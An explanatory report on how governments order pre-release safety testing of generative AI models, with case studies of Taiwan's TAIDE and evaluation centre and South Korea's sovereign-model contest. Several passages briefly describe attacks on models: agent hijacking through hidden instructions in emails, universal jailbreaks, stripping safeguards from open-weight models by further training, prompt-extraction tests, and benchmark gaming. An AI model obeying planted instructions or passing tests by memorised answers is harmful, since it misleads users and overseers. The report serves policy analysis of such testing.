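# How governments order the safety testing of national and foreign generative AI models before public release

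## What is tested before release, and what can come first

A generative AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind on request. Private companies make most of the widely used models, and the largest of those companies are American. Since late 2022, some governments have funded their own models, and several have set up public institutes to test models from any developer. Officials must decide whether testing has to finish before a model's public release, whether to test domestic or foreign models first, and what to do when another country's testers want to go first.

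### Why governments want their own models

A national model is one that a government builds, funds or formally selects as the country's own. The usual argument for a national model starts with language. Models sold worldwide work best in the languages with the most text, so speakers of Khmer, Lao or Burmese get a worse product. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, trace SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore's government funds for Southeast Asian languages, partly to this gap. They add that an agency that sends citizens' records to a foreign company's servers may expose those records to foreign law and surveillance. An agency that depends on a foreign supplier also has little protection if the supplier raises its prices, alters the model or suspends the service. Several of them built SEA-LION or its Swiss counterpart, Apertus, so they are hardly neutral, but they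 stress that neither country requires anyone to use its national model.

*Sovereign AI* (2025) finds the same worry about foreign providers in India, which has committed roughly $1.14 billion to computing capacity and multilingual tools, and in Saudi Arabia, which has launched a state-backed company to make Arabic models. It is less clear how large a model this worry justifies. According to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), small models on locally controlled hardware can match a commercial chatbot on well-defined administrative tasks.

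Governments rarely start building national generative AI models for safety reasons. Lu and colleagues report that Singapore's main aim was to learn how to train such models, and that security concerns about commercial services came second. When a project has industrial or linguistic aims, those aims tend to determine the launch date, and the safety tests have to be scheduled around it.

A state can be a model's developer or funder, its buyer, or its examiner. As developer or funder, it can inspect everything, including the trained parameters (the weights), and can make funding conditional on tests. As buyer, it can write tests into the contract. Australia, for example, signed a twelve-month agreement with OpenAI, but governments seldom publish the terms of such deals. As examiner, it tests models it neither made nor bought, through an evaluation body such as Britain's AI Security Institute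 (AISI) or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bodies like AISI in ten other countries.

A state may hold all three roles at once. A ministry that both funds and tests a model has a stake in the model's launch going well.

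### From training to public access

Developers first train a model on raw data, which gives it its general abilities, and then train it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. They run their own tests during or after this training. Some tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scores that can be compared across models. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this routinely before they release large models.

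If outside testers get access to a model before release, they get it between the model's completion and its launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from no pre-release access to more than twenty business days. Access more often lasts days than weeks. AISI and the research firm Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones for the model or to repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

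A limited trial may follow. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to larger and larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. Testing that finishes during such a trial still counts as pre-release evaluation, because the general public cannot use or download the model. However, problems can occur before that testing is finished, because the partners are already able to use the model.

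After public release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and corrects faults, and outside testers may examine it again. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI apply both before and after release. CAISI announced that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that remained unreleased.

Testing a model before release can protect the public only if someone is willing to delay the release. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its downloadable model gpt-oss for more safety testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the developer alone makes such decisions. Even testing at launch may be late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building the model.

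### Safety, security, and language and values

Evaluation bodies and developers run tests of three broad kinds, which an example question for each will tell apart.

- A safety evaluation covers harmful, false or discriminatory output, and help with serious harm. Will the model give a user instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen?
- A security evaluation covers attacks on the model, leaks of data, and the model's own ability to carry out cyberattacks. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, does the model forward them?
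- A language and values test covers knowledge of a country's language and society, and whether the answers fit views held there. Asked in Korean who owns the islets of Dokdo, which Japan also claims, what does the model reply?

The email trick is an example of agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attacker planting instructions in material that the model will process on a user's behalf. A model can decline every dangerous request that its user types and still carry out a dangerous instruction hidden in a web page, because declining requests and telling a document's contents apart from the user's orders are separate learned behaviours.

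CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found mixed results overall. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, but it appeared more robust against hijacking than other Chinese models of its type. This is weaker evidence of uneven safety than it seems, because the first comparison is with American models and the second is with Chinese ones. A model that fell between the two groups on every measure would produce the same pair of findings.

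The better reason for keeping the scores apart is that the tests measure different things. Singapore's team had to build its own benchmark, SEA-HELM, because good test material in languages such as Lao and Khmer did not exist. A high score on such a benchmark means that a model understands requests in Khmer, including harmful ones, but does not show whether it refuses the harmful ones.

The right answer on a values test also depends on who is marking it. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it reported security and political findings separately, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many answers that CAISI judged inaccurate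 or misleading. Chinese examiners would presumably accept some of those political answers, whereas any government would fail a model that hands over a user's files. For a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" (for the Chinese Communist Party) beside the ordinary capability benchmarks.

A locally built model may also fail a test of local knowledge. New York City spent over $600,000 on its own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. Lu and colleagues cite this case as a warning against building without enough data or skill.

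### Three kinds of order

"Testing first" can refer to three separate choices. A government can require tests before release or accept them afterwards. It can test domestic or foreign models first, and officials defend either order on grounds of risk, resources or industrial policy. It can also insist on seeing a model before another government does. In September 2026, for instance, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

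These choices affect one another, sometimes unintentionally. CAISI tests American models before release because their developers have agreed to provide them. It has no comparable agreement with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 by running the published model on cloud computers it chose. Much of this pattern may result from when each model becomes available, though it could look like a policy of testing domestic models first.

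### Why the date matters more for open weights

Some models are available only through a company's servers. If a tester finds a fault in one of these a month after launch, the company can change the model for every user at once, restrict it or switch it off. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals across many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a closed laboratory can patch a model after such a discovery.

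Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the developer cannot then take the model back, because people who already have the files can keep sharing them even after a website removes them. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to close. The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further. Transformer reports that hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the safeguards stripped out have appeared since its release.

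Testing an open-weight model after release can therefore lead to a warning, or to a corrected version that users are free to ignore. A company can still repair a model that runs on its own servers, although this will not undo earlier harm. The difference matters for national models because public developers often want others to reuse their work, and both SEA-LION and Apertus can be downloaded.

Open weights also change what a test before release has to cover. AISI notes that questioning the model and reading its answers is useful, but does not let auditors assess what happens when somebody modifies it. A refusal in such a test shows only how the unmodified model behaves. It is more important to find out what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and the developer needs to know this before release.

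### Domestic models on foreign foundations

Models are easy to sort into domestic and foreign by the developer's address, but many domestic models start from a base model, an already trained model that another developer then trains further. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch. For the second and third versions, the team used open models from abroad because frontier developers were using more computing power and data than a government team could legally and practically obtain. One third-generation model has 70 billion parameters and builds on Llama, from the American company Meta. According to figures in Lu and colleagues, the Singapore team continued the training on about 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), while Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. By this rough comparison, the team added a little over 1 per cent of the original amount, plus a further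 round of instruction training.

A rule that puts domestic models first would give this largely foreign product priority. If foreign models came first instead, testers would already have examined most of it, but they could not simply reuse the result, since further training can weaken safeguards as well as add languages. They would also lack information, because most "open-source" models are open only in their weights and the original developer has not fully disclosed the training data. Taiwan's national model, also built on foreign base models, raises the same difficulty.

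### What testers need, and why a developer can refuse

Testers can find dangerous answers before release through ordinary use of the model, by sending it questions and reading the replies. However, they cannot tell from a refusal whether the model is able to do the task.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of this kind. AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Both models broke into the network. AISI states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, so a full judgement also needs a test with the safeguards on.

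Testers can do the most when they have access to the model's weights. They can examine its internal activity while it runs, and they can train it further to learn what a determined misuser could make of it. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level of access for models with a step-change in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls only for "appropriate" access and does not specify what that means.

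Developers have reasons to give testers less access. Detailed outputs can let an outsider infer a model's size and design, a version without safeguards would be valuable to criminals if it leaked, and every extra week of testing takes staff time and may delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues think that secure facilities, contracts and restricted accounts would solve most of these problems, and other industries do manage similar ones. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as still at the developer's discretion, and AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

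A foreign developer is under even less pressure to agree, and its own government may be pressing it not to. AISI's director wrote in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The following month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing of the newest models would continue, but he warned against assuming that any such arrangement was permanent for a country "reliant on someone else's technology" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A government does control its own market, so it can decline to buy a model that its testers have not seen or, as China does, keep a service closed to the public until the provider has registered it.

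## Taiwan: a national model and a national evaluation centre

In 2023, Taiwan began work on a national model and a public testing centre under separate government bodies. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level research body, leads work on the model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE). The Ministry of Digital Affairs set up the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC). There is no evidence that the council waited for AIEC's results before it released TAIDE, although the arrangement seemed well suited to testing before release because AIEC did not need a foreign company's permission to see the model. The scores that AIEC now publishes mostly measure models' knowledge of Taiwan, whatever country the models come from.

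People in Taiwan write Mandarin in traditional characters, while China uses simplified ones, and everyday vocabulary differs too. A model trained mainly on sources from China may answer a Taiwanese user fluently but in the wrong words, or with Beijing's account of history. CNA's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式AI 對抗中國內容影響* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, describes Taiwan's push for domestic models as an attempt to offset the Chinese content in other models' training data.

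### How the release date of TAIDE moved

The council announced TAIDE in February 2023 and presented its first results in June, after four months of work on a version with 7 billion parameters. The Taipei Times put the budget at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (US$65 million to US$98 million). Officials planned a commercial version for the end of the year. They hoped to offer industry and government users a trial version with 13 billion parameters once the national computing centre had its new processors running in October. The digital ministry announced its testing centre in September, after this timetable had been set.

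In March 2024 Chuang and Chen, in *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use*, described the smaller, commercial model as reportedly complete. The council released it as TAIDE-LX-7B on 15 April 2024, three and a half months after the original deadline. The delay could have left time for tests, but it does not show that anyone ran them.

The council also released the 13-billion-parameter version, but only for research. Focus Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* (2024) gives no safety reason for this restriction, although the arrangement resembles a staged release. Businesses could download the smaller model immediately. There were more than 6,000 downloads in the first half month, and none could have been recalled if AIEC had then found a serious fault.

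Before the release, in 2023, the digital ministry held workshops in Taipei and Tainan and an online consultation, in which members of the public helped to write a "constitutional" document for TAIDE's training. The state computing centre, NCHC, says in *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024) that the models prevent inappropriate responses, as well as writing letters and translating. Neither public advice on how the model should behave nor a claim by an organisation close to the project can replace a test by outsiders.

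Partners had probably used the model before the public could, since the council presented finished applications on 3 May 2024, less than three weeks after the release. They included a chatbot that helps schoolchildren learn Taiwanese Hokkien and English, a search engine for agricultural questions, and a tool that bank employees use to look up their bank's products.

Both 2024 versions build on Meta's Llama 2. Lee Yuh-jye, one of the project's leaders, explained this choice by noting that Meta had trained its newer Llama 3 on 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors, while TAIDE had 72. A copy of the project's history, *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, mentions a later version built on Llama 3.1 and then, on 22 August 2025, a 12-billion-parameter version built on Google's Gemma 3. The council updated the Gemma version on 13 February 2026. The developers had trained it further on selected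 Taiwanese text to improve its knowledge of local history and geography and to rid its answers of phrases that sound like translations.

Test results for the 2024 version of TAIDE have little bearing on the one people download today, because TAIDE has since moved from Meta's base model to Google's. The two base models learned from different data and went through different safety training.

### Whether the centre tested TAIDE before release

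The digital ministry's deputy minister, Lee Huai-jen, announced the centre in September 2023. According to the Taipei Times, he added that the science council would evaluate and test TAIDE. So at that point the government expected the model's developer to do at least some of the testing.

AIEC opened on 6 December 2023, with representatives of TAIDE, Meta and Microsoft attending. ECCT's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre* reports that the centre's first target was language models. Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) says that preliminary testing had already begun but does not name the models. The centre opened four months before TAIDE's commercial release, so there was time to test it.

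The most direct evidence is an undated remark by Audrey Tang, then the digital minister. Tang told other developers that AIEC had "already commenced evaluation for the TAIDE model", which was available to download by then, and invited them to join the pilot "as TAIDE did". The remark establishes that TAIDE joined the pilot before them, and suggests that its evaluation was still under way after the model became public. Whether the evaluation began before 15 April 2024 remains unclear from the remark.

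The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *本部各單位業務報告書面資料* summarises its units' work for December 2023, the month AIEC opened, but the summary mentions neither the centre nor TAIDE. The list of achievements in *112年度單位決算*, the 2023 accounts of the Administration for Digital Industries, which is responsible for AIEC, also omits both. These documents therefore do not show whether AIEC tested TAIDE before its release. Most likely, AIEC started testing the model around the time of its release, as a trial of its own methods, and the release did not depend on the results.

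Two days after the release, on 17 April 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, AIEC could already test any open-weight model without asking, but Tang proposed an agreement instead. The centre could then test models as companies released them or prepared them for release, and tell the companies whether each new version had improved or got worse. The ministry reported in a press release that all four companies were positive and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement.

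A preliminary agreement does not show that a test was completed. AIEC later published scores for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and for several Chinese models, but nothing shows that it tested any of them before the public could use them. It could produce these scores without testing before release, because its testing tool sends questions to a model over the internet and collects the answers, which any paying customer can do once a model is on sale. AIEC would need the developer's help only to test a model before release.

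### The ten criteria of 2024

AIEC's original aims were much broader than its present scores suggest. Tang believed that it tested for a wider range of risks than any counterpart abroad. Its ten criteria were safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. The Administration for Digital Industries defined them in March 2024, a month before TAIDE's release, in its draft guideline *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024).

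This draft defines "safety" more narrowly than most discussions of generative AI do. It concerns what happens when part of a system fails, and whether the failure injures people or damages property or the environment. The agency expected testers to judge this under existing regulations, on sites such as factories and roads. The definition suits driverless cars but doesn't cover a model that works perfectly and gives someone instructions for a weapon.

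The draft sets out automated tests for five of the criteria:

- Accuracy: does the model use Taiwanese vocabulary?
- Reliability: can it pick out the key words of a short text, and does it notice wrong characters or a scrambled word order?
- Security: can an attacker's message make it reveal its hidden instructions or ignore its rules?
- Privacy: do its answers contain anything in the form of an identity number, a telephone number or a credit card number?
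- Fairness: does its answer change when the tester changes one characteristic of the person in the question, such as age, religion or disability?

Tang used the word for potato to explain the accuracy test to the foreign companies. A model asked to put a sentence about potatoes into Taiwanese Mandarin should write 馬鈴薯, not 土豆, the usual word in China, which means "peanut" to many people in Taiwan. AIEC planned to show developers a sample of these questions and hold back the rest, so that nobody could train a model on the answers. Developers also had to supply the settings they ran the model with, such as how much randomness it allows in its replies, so that the centre tested the product customers would use.

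The draft defines the other five criteria, including safety, but provides no automated tests for them. Tang told the companies that some criteria needed expert review or the views of the public, and the ministry was holding its public consultations partly for that purpose. Even so, the security, privacy and fairness tests would have let AIEC begin to address the questions that evaluation bodies elsewhere ask.

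The guideline is voluntary, so a developer could decline all of it. It borrows four levels of risk from the European Union's draft AI law and recommends testing for language-model products at the high level, such as software that marks examinations or screens job applicants. Chatbots fall into the "limited" level, where the company decides whether to test. On this reading, nobody had to test TAIDE as a basic dialogue model, although using it to grade pupils would have moved it to the high level.

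### The three scores that AIEC publishes now

AIEC has published benchmark results regularly since October 2025. The results consist of three percentages. By March 2026, when the *Liberty Times* reporter 邱 (Chiu) described the method, the centre had tested more than a hundred models, including most of the American and Chinese ones.

Two of them come from Taiwan's university entrance examination. AIEC gives each model the last five years of questions from the Chinese and social studies papers. The Chinese questions test reading and reasoning in the language, and the social studies questions test knowledge of Taiwan's history, politics and society. Human experts wrote the questions and the answers are known, so the marking should be uncontroversial. But past papers circulate freely, so a model's training data may include the questions and answers, in which case a high score partly reflects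 memory. The 2024 vocabulary test guarded against this better because its questions were hidden.

The third score measures "Taiwan values". AIEC asks about matters on which Taiwanese society largely agrees, and it designs some of the questions so that the agreed view differs from the Chinese government's. A model scores well if its replies fit the Taiwanese view. Neither 邱 nor UDN's later report on the results, *台灣主權 AI 評測出爐 近40家業者參與、4家國產模型表現亮眼* (2026), explains how officials establish that a consensus exists or how they mark an answer that presents both positions. Those choices could change a score considerably. For example, a model that sets out two sides of a sovereignty dispute might get full marks, half or none.

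The ministry has reason to want such a test, and Japan plans a test of cultural fit. But the choice of questions partly determines which models score badly. If some questions are written to distinguish the Taiwanese view from Beijing's, models that have learned Beijing's view will lose points on them. Those low scores confirm that the test can detect that view, but do not show that the models know less about Taiwan.

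### The results of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 AIEC published a new round of results, and 邱 reported the main figures. The centre divides models at 13 billion parameters to avoid comparing small models with much larger ones. The report gives only ranges for many foreign models.

| Model | Developer's country | Taiwan values | Chinese exam | Social studies exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | | |
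| TAIDE 12B (on Gemma 3) | Taiwan | 84% | 54.49% | 58.78% |
| Gemma 4, GPT-5-nano | United States | not given | over 60–70% | over 60–70% |
| Qwen, GLM | China | mostly 40–60% | some above 70% | some above 70% |
| **Large models** | | | | |
| ACE-1-24B | Taiwan | 100% | 83.78% | 71.57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 | United States | 80–90% | about 80–90% | about 80–90% |
| Grok-3 | United States | 92% | not given | relatively low |
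| DeepSeek, Qwen | China | lower on average than American and Taiwanese models | up to 80–90% | up to 80–90% |

TAIDE did well on values for a small model but poorly on the examinations. It answered little more than half of the Chinese questions correctly, and Google's newer Gemma 4 beat it on both examination papers without any special training by the Taiwanese government. This is an awkward result for a project meant to serve users of traditional Chinese. Comparing TAIDE with the unmodified Gemma 3 of the same size, which the council started from, would be a fairer measure of what the council's training achieved.

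ACE-1 comes from APMIC, a Taiwanese company, so it is a domestic model rather than a national one. With 24 billion parameters, it beat many models several times its size on the Chinese paper. Its perfect score on values is harder to interpret because it may reflect careful training on Taiwanese material or training aimed at this kind of question. The test also cannot measure further improvement once a model reaches 100%.

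The results also suggest that knowledge and values are separate. Chinese models did well on the examinations, whose social studies paper covers Taiwanese history and politics, but badly on values. Grok-3 scored 92% on values but had a weaker result in social studies. A buyer who wants a model to explain Taiwanese institutions to the public would learn more from the examination results.

All these models were already available when AIEC published the May results. The latest TAIDE had been public for eleven weeks, and Grok-3 for more than a year. The scores can help people choose a model, but they came too late to affect developers' decisions to release them.

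### Whether the scores measure safety

These tests arguably measure part of safety, because false or misleading output is a safety problem and a model that applies the wrong country's law can do damage. According to UDN, the present digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, warned that a foreign model may reply in traditional Chinese while relying on another country's legal system or political narrative. A tenant in Taipei who asks about an eviction, for example, could get an answer based on Chinese law. Tang had also told the foreign companies that manipulation attacks accompanied Taiwan's election of January 2024. A chatbot that repeats a hostile government's claims could mislead voters in much the same way.

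But the three scores measure little else about safety. Like Singapore's language benchmark, they do not show whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model with no safeguards could score 100% on every test. Examination scores also tend to rise with general ability, and more able models are usually more useful to people who want to do harm, so a high score is as much a reason for caution as for confidence unless the model also undergoes other tests.

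The gap will matter more as Taiwanese firms specialise. Lin noted that they are building models for finance, law, education and nursing. A nursing model could pass the social studies test and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

AIEC may test more than it publishes in these tables. According to the mashdigi headline *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*, the same model passed an AIEC "trustworthy test", which sounds like a separate procedure and may draw on the ten criteria. If so, its results would be more useful to the public than more precise scores on the Chinese examination. The figures that the ministry presents to the press are only language and values scores.

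### Publishing results only with consent

In May 2026 APMIC became the first domestic company to agree to have its results published. By 2 September nearly 40 local companies had taken part in testing. UDN named four developers with strong results, including APMIC and the research institute of Hon Hai (Foxconn). Lin told companies not to worry about a poor score, because the ministry would help them improve, and said it would publish good results with the company's consent.

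This rule distorts any comparison between domestic and foreign models as groups. Suppose ten local firms scored 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95, and only those above 80 agreed to publish. The public would see an average of 90, although the true average was 72.5. AIEC can test Chinese models without permission, at least where their weights are open, and it has published scores of 40–60% for several. The tables therefore show both strong and weak Chinese models, but only those Taiwanese models whose developers were happy with their results.

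Free testing probably strengthens the effect. Company representatives told UDN that each test elsewhere costs them about NT$1 million to NT$2 million (roughly US$30,000 to US$60,000), and that they may have to pay again after improving a model. In Taiwan, a firm can submit a model, get free advice, presumably resubmit it, and agree to publication once the score is good. This is a sensible way to improve products, but the published score may be the best of several attempts, while a foreign model may have been tested only once.

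Despite this distortion, each published score still describes how one model did, and readers can compare ACE-1 with GPT-5 if AIEC gave both the same questions under the same conditions. The ministry also published the national model's weak score, TAIDE's 54.49% in Chinese. But the tables cannot support the general claim that Taiwanese models understand Taiwan better than foreign ones. To support that claim, the ministry would have to publish every domestic result, though it could leave out the companies' names.

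Still, there is a practical argument for consent. The guideline is voluntary, so Taiwan cannot compel companies to submit models, and a small firm that risked public embarrassment might not take part. Participation rose from the first consenting company in May to nearly 40 participants in September, but these figures measure different things, and free testing may explain as much of the rise as privacy does.

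### Why the ministry tests models for nothing

Lin wants Taiwanese models because a model's servers are subject to the law of the country where they are located, and because a model usually reflects the views of the country that trained it. AIEC's scores are relevant only to the second reason, since test questions cannot reveal where a company keeps its servers.

The rest of the explanation is that the ministry set up AIEC to promote Taiwan's AI industry and open markets at home and abroad. It expects independent scores to help companies win customers, including government agencies. When the centre opened, officials planned to offer free testing at first and introduce charges gradually. In September 2026 testing was still free, and the ministry had budgeted for it for the following year. The ministry also subsidises the computing power that some firms use to train their models, so it funds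 developers as well as testing models.

Lin was openly pleased with the September results. He had hoped local models would do reasonably well, and some ranked near the top against far larger competitors. He took this as proof that Taiwan can train its own models. The results are fair evidence of that for the models that did well, though the tests were designed around Taiwan.

By 29 July 2026 AIEC had tested 163 models, 32 more than at the start of May, according to CNA's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). Lin now thinks Taiwan could sell the testing, along with software for managing computing power, to other governments that want their own models. The ministry also plans to let universities and Academia Sinica, the national research academy, submit models or propose subjects for testing. Researchers could then ask for the security and privacy tests that the agency drafted in 2024.

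## South Korea: a state contest for national models, with safety tests after release

South Korea's government pays for national models but leaves companies to build them. It runs a contest in which teams train large models on processors the state provides, and eliminates teams after each round. The ministry that runs the contest can drop a team that refuses an examination, whereas Taiwan's evaluation centre relies on local companies to volunteer. The Korean ministry has used this power mainly to check whether the models are original, capable and useful. The AI Safety Institute, a public body, had tested 42 domestic and foreign models for safety by August 2026, none of them before release.

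### Five teams and a rule about originality

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers can adapt to particular tasks. In August the ministry chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Their target was about 95% of the performance of the world's best models. According to Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*, the comparison was with models released in the previous six months, so the target would rise as better models came out.

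The teams presented their first models in December 2025, ahead of the first evaluation. Critics soon accused some teams of plagiarism because they had used open-source code and components from other models. In January 2026 the ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI from the contest.

Naver Cloud was eliminated over its model's originality. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the team had used open-source video and audio encoders, which convert pictures and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. The licences allowed this, but the ministry expected a team that used an open model to reset its weights completely and retrain them on its own data. It also wanted models free of any outside licence that could limit the state's control over them.

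Taiwan's TAIDE would fail this rule because it starts from Google's Gemma 3. The ministry's reasons were technical and political, but the rule also affects safety testing. A model trained from scratch inherits no safety training from Google or Meta, and no other country's testers have examined an earlier version of it, so Korean testers have no earlier safety work to build on. However, they can ask the developer about all of the training data.

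The ministry had planned to keep four teams and now had three, so it offered the open place to new applicants. Naver Cloud declined to reapply, and a smaller company, Motif Technologies, took the place.

### What safety was worth in the score

In January the ministry scored each model out of 100. Ten outside specialists awarded up to 35 points after reading the technical reports and training logs. A group of 49 experienced users, including founders of AI start-ups, awarded up to 25 for the usefulness and cost of websites built with the models. The other 40 points were for benchmark results, including 10 for tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. The ministry changed some of these weights for the second round in August.

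| Part of the score | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIA tests | 10 | 15 |
| International benchmarks | 20 | 25 |
| Tests matched to each team's own target | 10 | 0 |
| Expert review | 35 | 35 |
| Specialist users | 25 | 15 |
| Members of the public | 0 | 10 |

LG AI Research won the January round with 90.2 points: 33.6 for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from the users. The five teams averaged 79.7, so the other four averaged about 77.

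The NIA tests covered mathematics, reasoning, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety. If these five fields had equal weight, safety was worth 2 points in 100. LG and SK Telecom shared the best NIA score, 9.2 out of 10, so on the same assumption each scored at least 1.2 out of 2 for safety. A team with no points for safety could still have made up the loss elsewhere. In the user assessment alone, for example, LG finished 4.2 points above the average.

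Two points could not have kept Naver Cloud in the contest, because the ministry disqualified it regardless of its score. They could have kept NC AI in only if its score was very close to that of the team above it. The experts may also have considered safety when they awarded their 35 points, which would make its real weight somewhat higher. Even so, the ministry required originality for a team to stay in the contest, while safety was one source of points among many. It could also have required every team to reach a minimum safety score before its model advanced.

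### A closer second round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* gives the four teams' average scores as 22.5 for benchmarks, 28.8 for expert review and 17.6 for users, a total of 68.9.

SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points and Upstage second with 69.9, according to 이 (Lee) of Newspim in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. That leaves about 135 points for LG and Motif together. LG finished third, below 69.9, so Motif must have scored at least 65, at most about five points behind LG. If NIA kept its five equal fields, safety was now worth 3 points, which could have decided which team was eliminated in a contest this close.

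Nothing suggests that safety decided Motif's exit. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, attributed it to lower marks for usability and practical use. Motif's model scored 47, the best of the four, on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, and Motif appealed. LG had the weakest benchmark results but the highest marks from the experts and the public. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the experts credited LG with good management of AI risks. LG's model also ranked ninth in the world on a measure of how rarely a model invents answers. Safety therefore played some part in the August evaluation, mostly as one strength that reviewers could reward.

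The round also raised doubts about what a good benchmark score shows. The inews24 article *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서 [Seo], 2026) describes claims that an American data company, AfterQuery, had approached the teams in July with material that would raise their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. People in the industry were not satisfied, because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot tell from them what data the team used in training.

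A safety test has the same weakness. A team that knows the questions can train its model to refuse those requests, and the model may still answer similar ones. Keeping the questions hidden, as Taiwan's centre planned to do in 2024, would help, but the Korean ministry has instead moved towards more consultation with the teams. Seo's later article, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (2026), reports that officials will settle the third round's criteria with the companies and adjust them as technology changes. This is reasonable for a contest about usefulness, since the companies know what customers want, but it would be a poor way to choose safety questions.

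### The change of plan in October

By the autumn, the ministry had accepted that the contest alone would not produce a model to match the world's best. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* quotes Ryu as saying the gap had widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. In May and June, the ministry consulted about ten experts from large AI companies, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on a completely different scale.

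The ministry therefore kept the contest and added a separate programme for frontier models, the most capable of their time. In its budget proposal for 2027, it set aside 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) for the new programme, including 3.85 trillion for processors. The contest now concentrates on models for industry and public services. The ministry will choose its two winners in February 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes doubts from two academics. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects users to prefer a successful frontier model, which would weaken the case for the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data.

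Ryu justified strong domestic models partly by national security, and cited export controls that other countries were beginning to impose. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the frontier programme was also a response to cyberattacks. These are reasons to finish the models quickly, but also to test them thoroughly, because a model that can defend networks against a skilled attacker can probably also help such an attacker.

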